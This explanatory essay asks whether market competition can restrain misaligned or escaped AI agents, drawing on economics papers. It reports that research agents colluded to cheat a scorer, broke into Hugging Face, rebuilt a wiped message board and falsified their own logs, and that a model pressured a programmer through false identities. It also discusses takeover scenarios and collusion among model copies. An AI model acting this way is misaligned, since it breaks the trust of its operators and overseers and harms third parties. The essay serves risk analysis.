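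Outsiders often learned of these events late. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the Medicare agent opened non-public files and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by having AI search 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed the January case. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says staff discovered that case in August. Developers may therefore find an even earlier first harmful action as they go through old records.

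#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, suffered the most serious attack. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack came mainly from a research model that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model most responsible therefore had no equivalent on the market that customers could have used to compete with it.

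OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and some 700 joined the attack. The behaviour began well before the test. An agent left a note for others during a training run on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity later that month. The security staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

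METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task within four hours. The agents believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and Greenblatt says their most common reason for attacking was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Earlier reports had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) said they were looking for these in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had been exploring what it could do rather than trying to break things.

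Some agents joined the attack to obtain passwords or shared computing infrastructure. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information that might help the whole group. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They paid for none of these resources and apparently wanted them for the test.

The agents in the attack were still not self-sustaining, because they were running on OpenAI's computers in tests that OpenAI had started. The company stopped those tests and quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the agents had shown some ability to recover. OpenAI unknowingly wiped their message board when it repaired its systems in early July, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

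#### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times in late July and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters turned off, took the other two. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute says that the attempts failed and that it is uncertain how far the model understood that its targets were real people.

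In the most troubling case, which Anthropic later reviewed, Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting harmful code, the Associated Press reports. Anthropic found it very difficult to stop the model's attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. That makes it less plausible that the model acted this way only because it didn't know the people were real, though Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way. False identities would also be useful to a system trying to support itself, because it would need to open accounts and persuade people to pay it.

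#### Ordinary work and attempts to make money

These incidents mostly come from hacking tests, which ask agents to do something dangerous. OpenAI has also measured how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in ordinary work, by giving it real coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given an earlier model. In about one in 400 tasks, it did something a reasonable user would probably neither expect nor accept. Transformer's two examples are uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service and making up research results. At that rate, a company that gives such a model 10,000 tasks a day could expect about 25 of these actions daily, although most would be far less serious than a break-in.

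The clearest case involving money dates from December 2025, when researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn digital coins). Hindustan Times describes these only as attempts, so they don't show that ROME could support itself. But mining is one way an AI could make money without selling any work, so cheaper rivals wouldn't hold it back.

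Developers continued to disclose incidents in October and November. On 18 November OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training models to resist malicious instructions caused this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That was a record, but only slightly above the 10.5 a day it had counted in March, so the summer's events may have caused alarm more because of their severity than their number.

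### What happens when developers hold models back

Developers have responded to dangerous abilities by limiting who can use their best models. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that OpenAI released it to everyone but trained and filtered it to refuse dangerous requests, except from people it had vetted. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

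Later that month OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Its researchers had found that the model was much better at completing tasks but also took unauthorised actions, the Associated Press reports.

Holding a model back lowers the risk to the public because fewer people can misuse it, fewer copies of it act on the open internet, and the developer has time to correct its behaviour. But it also delays the arrival of equally capable honest agents that could compete with an escaped copy. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and one copy escapes in February. Because the agents available to other people are weaker, the copy can sell its work for twice what it costs and double its capital every month. If it starts with $1,000, it will have $4,000 if the public gets the model in April, and $256,000 if the developer waits until October.

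The example assumes that a copy of the model escapes, which holding the model back is supposed to prevent. So the value of delaying release depends on how well the developer guards the model. A leak involving Mythos led Transformer to question whether Anthropic's security was good enough. If thieves or an escaped system can use the model but honest sellers can't, the public loses the protection of both restricted access and competition.

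A developer acting alone usually can't delay equal competitors for long. While Anthropic was withholding a model, people could pay to use GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking, and the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the best. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder, though thezvi thought it was too early to know whether either was as good as its test scores suggested. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. These delays probably lasted weeks or a few months. That matters little in a market that takes years to adopt agents, but it could matter in programming.

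Governments could lengthen the delay by applying it to every developer. In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them. These rules would keep some misaligned systems off the market, but would do much less about models that misbehave during training or testing, before they are sold.

Restrictions on particular skills can leave some markets with fewer AI agents than others. An agent that refuses advanced hacking requests can still sell bookkeeping or simple programs, but it can't compete to find serious security flaws. That work can pay well. thezvi reports that a group used ChatGPT to find a way to break into Google's Chrome browser and claimed a $250,000 reward. A misaligned system with unrestricted skills might earn such rewards with few AI rivals, although it would need a person or a convincing false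 identity to collect them. Giving only vetted users the full abilities adds some AI competitors to these markets.

Banks also appear to be growing more cautious, like the firms that lost trust in unsupervised agents over the summer. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can access, and India's central bank has proposed that banks be able to override or switch off AI models. These sensible precautions make it less likely that agents will crowd financial markets soon.

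### How well people contained these systems

Unauthorised harmful action came before agents had crowded most markets, so the competition argument's timing premise is false for that level of danger. But the argument was never strong at that level, because it is mainly about systems that can pay for their own operation. Investigators have found no sign of such a system. In the best-documented cases, people stopped the agents, most of which had been running in hacking tests. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to tests that staff or contractors had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

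OpenAI's agents are harder to excuse in this way, because they worked around the company's restrictions. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security or otherwise affected them. While its review was still under way, it told ITPro that it had found nothing else as severe or large as the Hugging Face attack.

Some of these incidents lasted hours or days before people stopped them, and a system trying to escape could do a lot in that time. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been acting over several days. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of a research model getting round its network limits, and a member of staff responded three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped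 it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware.

Containment may have worked mainly because the agents weren't trying to avoid it. Some of the agents at OpenAI altered the records of their own actions, and investigators found false entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied. Greenblatt reports that these were easily noticed trials, and that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

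Cotra, one of the investigators, takes little comfort from this in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She points out that people read the same records as the scorer, so agents with a different aim could have used the same methods against those people. At the end of August 2026, she expected the best agents to be capable of a hidden and lasting rogue deployment within six months. Such a deployment could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its AI development. If governments and armies had come to depend on those systems by then, it might be able to seize power.

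She describes the Hugging Face attack as more than halfway to an AI takeover. This is her personal judgement about how quickly agents' behaviour is changing, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. A reader of her post suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that cooperation and concealment helped. This explanation fits what investigators know about the agents' motives. It is only partly reassuring, because a hard enough task could give agents a reason to stay hidden even if they had no lasting desire for power.

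In Cotra's scenario, the misaligned system sells nothing. Its developer supplies its computing power and trains more capable successors, so it could pass through the middle danger level without ever earning money. Competition from rivals could reduce the revenue that pays for the developer's chips, but that would affect the company's honest models just as much. Stopping the system would depend on monitoring, security and the ability to shut models down. Competition would matter only if the system left its developer and had to pay for its own computing power.

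## When the crowd runs on the same models as the misaligned system

The competition argument relies on honest agents to keep prices low, but many of those agents may run on the same model as the misaligned system. Suppose a company releases a model in March and 5,000 firms switch their agents to it by April. If training gave the model a goal that nobody intended, all 5,000 firms have misaligned agents as soon as they switch. Although the agents have separate owners, it makes little sense to ask whether the crowd or the misaligned system came first, because they are the same agents.

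How much a shared model matters depends on where the fault lies. If a careless instruction or a malicious web page causes a single copy to go wrong, the other copies are honest rivals of equal ability, which is the best case for the competition argument. A fault in the model's weights is present in every copy, but the copies may still have different goals. If each is pursuing a high score on its own task, it has no reason to spare the others, and they may undercut each other as readily as honest sellers would. If they are all pursuing the same change in the world, one copy's profit helps the others, and they have little reason to compete.

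### How few companies supply the models

In mid-2025 Anthropic accounted for 32 per cent of businesses' use of large language models in working products, OpenAI for 25 per cent and Google for 20 per cent, according to Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. Meta had 9 per cent and DeepSeek 1 per cent. OpenAI had held half of the market at the end of 2023.

TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that Menlo, a heavy investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI could be due to chance in so small a sample. heise online's *Changing of the guard* explains that the figures cover larger American companies and successful AI start-ups, and leave out consumer products. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI first,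 with about 56 per cent of business spending. The two firms measured different things and disagree about the leader, but they name the same three companies as the main suppliers.

Both surveys are about a year old or older, and they cover all business use of language models, not just agents. Supply may be more concentrated among coding agents. In Amplifying's recent sample of public code changes, Claude Code produced three quarters of those marked as an agent's work.

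Customers see much more variety than this. A later report from Menlo Ventures (2025) counts at least 50 AI products with annual recurring revenue above $100 million, and finds that more than half of businesses' AI spending in 2025 went to applications. But many applications use a model from one of the three large suppliers, so dozens of competing products can depend on a few models.

Many firms could change suppliers if a fault were discovered. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85 per cent used OpenAI and 55 per cent used Anthropic, so at least 40 per cent used both.

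If only one supplier's model is misaligned, Menlo's market-share figures imply that at least about two thirds of business use would still run on other companies' models. That should leave enough independent sellers to keep prices down in many markets. But if the misaligned model runs three quarters of the agents in a market, the remaining quarter would need much more computing power to take over the work.

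Discovering the fault could weaken competition for a while. A responsible developer would withdraw the model, and every firm that relied on it would have to stop selling or switch to another model. An escaped copy would keep selling, with fewer rivals and probably at higher prices.

### What an escaped copy takes with it

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine that a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars building an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. In the simplest version of this story, Alice outgrows Alpha because only Alpha has to spend extra resources keeping its own copy safe, which is called an "alignment tax". Xu and Shulman find this unconvincing because Alpha starts with 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources as Alice, so the tax would have to be very large for Alice to end up with much of the world's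 wealth.

They compare Alice with an employee with $100 million who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund. If the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, the employee would catch up in 13 years. One reader points out that with ordinary investment returns, such as 5 per cent a year for the fund and 10 per cent for the employee, catching up would take almost two centuries.

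But a hedge fund is worth more than its cash, because it has trading strategies that beat the market. An employee who has learned them may take away closer to 10 per cent of the fund's value than 0.01 per cent. Alice is in a stronger position than the employee, because it consists of the model's weights, which account for much of Alpha's value.

Alice could sell the weights to another company, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly over the model is worth one to three times its training cost, because investors who foresaw a thirtyfold return would already have bid up the price of chips and researchers. They also assume that competition from Beta halves the total profit and that Beta wins 10 to 50 per cent of the market. At the low end, the weights are worth this much to Beta:

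$1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion

Xu and Shulman put the high end at $1.5 trillion, although their assumptions seem to yield only half that ($3 trillion × ½ × 50%). At either figure, an escaped copy could become enormously rich from one sale, whatever the price of small software jobs.

Another reader objected that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, because the two can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure how this works in practice and had looked for data without success. The objection supports the competition argument, because if hundreds of firms already sell the work of authorised copies at close to cost, nobody will pay billions to join them. Rival developers also trail the leader by only months, so Beta would be buying a short lead. The weights would keep more of their value in places the developer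 doesn't serve, such as countries cut off by export controls, or if the developer had never released the model.

An escaped copy that competes for work with authorised copies is no more skilled than they are, but its costs may be lower. Honest firms pay the developer's price, which includes a profit margin, while the escaped copy pays only for computing power. If the margin is half the price, the escaped copy's costs are half those of honest firms, and it could grow quickly even in a crowded market unless staying hidden was expensive. The developer could remove this advantage by giving up its margin, but would lose that income from all its honest customers.

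In a comment on Xu and Shulman's essay, Kokotajlo doubts that resources are the right thing to compare. The copy of Alice still inside Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans, and perhaps no amount of money would change that. Alpha could call on the government for help, but its huge lead in wealth would be worth much less if the AI managing it favoured the escaped copy. Likewise, a crowd of authorised copies that shared the escaped copy's goal could help it with things it lacks, such as bank accounts, customers and access to companies' systems.

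### Pinter's model of misaligned agents in a market

Markets might restrain misaligned agents in another way, by making honest work more rewarding. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies an economy in which every firm's agent is misaligned in the same way. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, sets up the model as follows:

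1. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing the software the firm wanted.
2. The owner hires people to work alongside the useful AI, and the firm sells what they produce.
3. A common loss may then hit all firms at once and destroy part of their income. The more capacity the agents have diverted in total, the likelier this is.

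The agent cares about the firm's profit and about its score on the unauthorised task. It chooses how much capacity to divert, *b*, so as to maximise

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b ÷ b₀)

Here *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for the common loss, and *ψ* is how much the agent values its score. The constant *b₀* controls how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score.

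Price changes discourage agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees to complement it, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent gives up more profit for each additional unit of capacity it diverts.

The common loss counteracts this. As agents divert more, the loss becomes more likely and firms can expect to keep less of their profit. The agents' scores are unaffected, so diversion becomes more attractive by comparison.

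If this effect is strong enough, low and high diversion can both be stable. Pinter's example is a common loss that destroys 99 per cent of income, for which his equations have three solutions. The last two columns of the table follow from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Stable? | Chance of common loss | Share of income firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Yes | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | No | 83% | 18% |
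| 87% | Yes | 99% | 2% |

At 35 per cent, a small error in what agents expect of each other grows until diversion settles at one of the other two levels. At 87 per cent, each agent neglects its firm's work because it expects the others to do the same, which leaves almost no income worth earning.

To find plausible values, Pinter asked AI models about an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. He collected 12 assessments, three from each of four models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though he couldn't verify which versions had answered. Each assessment's central values allow only one outcome. Across the 12, agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent.

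This is weak evidence about real agents. The AI models themselves supplied the low figure for diversion without a common loss, and the calculation mainly shows that the risk of such a loss adds little to that figure. The models were also judging the behaviour of systems like themselves. Two of the 36 scenarios they proposed were much more pessimistic, implying a chance of common loss of about 68 and 83 per cent.

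Prices restrain agents only if the agents care about their firm's profit. An agent that cared only about the unauthorised task would divert everything it could, whatever happened to wages.

Pinter also considers a controller that directs the agents of many firms, as an outside AI supplier might. Unlike a single firm's agent, a large controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages that all its clients pay, which makes up for some of the lost output, and that it puts all their incomes at risk. If a common loss would destroy 99 per cent of income, as in the illustration, Pinter's equation implies that a single controller would divert nothing.

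The result is very different when the common loss is mild, as in the first assessment labelled as Claude's, where it destroys 10 per cent of income. With that assessment's values, Pinter's equation gives diversion of 2 per cent if every firm's agent acts alone, 13 per cent if there are three equal controllers, and 45 per cent if there is only one. In a market with three main suppliers, diversion could therefore depend heavily on whether copies of a model act separately or together.

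### Competition between superintelligences

Competition might also protect people from AI strong enough to take what it wants without selling anything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes several equally strong superintelligences that give no weight to human welfare. Each dominates one area and wants what the people there produce, which in Thompson's example is zinc.

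A superintelligence can steal all the zinc, in which case people move some of their production to a rival's area. Or it can "skim", taking little enough in each period that people stay. Skimming pays better if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where *S* is the gain from stealing everything now, *s* is what the AI gets in each later period after people have moved, and *T* is what it gets from skimming in each period. The AI's patience is *δ*, the value it places on income in the next period as a fraction of the same income now. If stealing brings in 100 at first and 10 in later periods, and skimming brings in 40, the AI skims as long as *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

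People still lose part of what they produce, and even this outcome requires that they can move and that the superintelligences remain rivals. If the AIs collude, people have nowhere better to go. Thompson argues that a patient AI without rivals would still leave people enough to keep producing, much as a ruler taxes subjects, but that people would be worse off than under competition.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, finds that competition stops helping people once AI no longer depends on them. Several AIs that don't care about people bid to work with them, and only one can win. If the winner produces 1 unit and gives people a share *x*, it keeps 1 − *x*. A loser produces only *θ*, the fraction it can manage without people. The AIs therefore raise their bids until 1 − *x* equals *θ*, and people get at most

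x = 1 − θ

Competition among AIs can raise people's share of output to as much as 80 per cent if AI can produce 20 per cent as much without people as with them, but only to 5 per cent if it can produce 95 per cent as much. Once AI can produce just as much without people, they get nothing, however many AIs are competing.

The two papers differ mainly over whether AI will keep wanting what people produce. Thompson assumes that it will, while Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it improves, but accepts that this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. The result in the zinc example depends on this assumption, because if the AI could run stolen mines itself and get 50 from them in each later period, stealing would beat skimming however patient the AI was.

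Thompson expects human work to stay useful because of comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything may still leave simple work to them and use its own computing power for something more valuable. Mohseni replies that people remain as well off as before AI only if their help is worth more to the AI than the resources they need.

Another of Mohseni's results bears directly on a crowd that shares a model. In a mixed population of AIs, the aligned ones leave some resources to people, while the misaligned ones keep everything unless a monitor catches them. AIs that keep more resources spread faster. If the monitors come from the same population, every AI that becomes misaligned also means one honest monitor fewer. Misaligned AIs take over once their share of the population exceeds

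1 − x ÷ (σ × q)

where *x* is now the share that aligned AIs leave to people, *q* is the chance of detection when all monitors are honest, and *σ* is the fraction of its resources that a misaligned AI loses when caught. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20 per cent, honest monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, and those caught lose everything. The tipping point is then 60 per cent. If a faulty update affected a model that ran a third of the agents, the misaligned ones would die out. If the model ran three quarters of them, the update would push the population past the tipping point at once.

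### Would the copies work together?

Copies of one model have more in common than any group of human sellers, and Mohseni warns that such copies "may bargain as one party". The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without permission, but they had the same developer and were taking the same test. Agents that work for different companies would have to find each other and then reach an agreement, even though their owners would be recording their actions and would want them to win sales.

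Secret cooperation is hard for people, partly because any member may inform on the rest. Military coups often fail because the plotters can't be sure who will support them. If 700 agents each had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, it would stay secret less than one time in a thousand. But copies of one model aren't independent. If one copy would keep quiet, the others probably would too, so the chance of secrecy could be much closer to 99 per cent.

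Copies of the same model might not need to communicate to collude. Two copies, each deciding whether to cut a high price of $100, could reason the same way and both keep it, leaving no messages for their owners to find. This is less likely if the owners give different instructions or use different versions of the model. A few outside sellers with enough computing power could also force the price down. Collusion between copies is therefore most worrying where one model runs most of the agents, or where no other model can do the work.

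Copies can also fail together without collusion. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of going wrong on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten go wrong each day. If they are copies that all react to the same malicious web page, nothing may happen for 99 days and all 1,000 may go wrong on the next. The average failure rate is the same, so it doesn't show whether the agents will fail together. Models from different suppliers could also fail together if they learned from similar data. Pinter leaves both collusion and weaknesses shared between suppliers to future research.

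An experiment on prices would be the most direct way to find out whether copies compete. Researchers could have agents sell identical work in a simulated market, using one model for all the sellers in some runs and several models in others. The number of sellers and their costs would stay the same. If prices fell equally far in both kinds of run, that would be good evidence that copies act as separate competitors. Runs in which the agents couldn't communicate would show whether copies keep prices high just by reasoning alike.

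Records from real markets would be harder to interpret. When a supplier releases a new model, many of its customers may change their prices on the same day because their costs have changed. A shared rise in prices that costs couldn't explain would suggest the agents were not competing independently.

Developers could also test whether a model favours its own copies. They could ask an agent to check other agents' work, and compare how often it reports the same misconduct by a copy and by another company's model. They could see whether it tries as hard to win a customer from a copy as from another company's model. Equal treatment would suggest that agents put their owners' interests ahead of any loyalty to their copies. But a misaligned model that recognised the test would have a reason to treat both equally, so evidence from ordinary commercial use would be more convincing.
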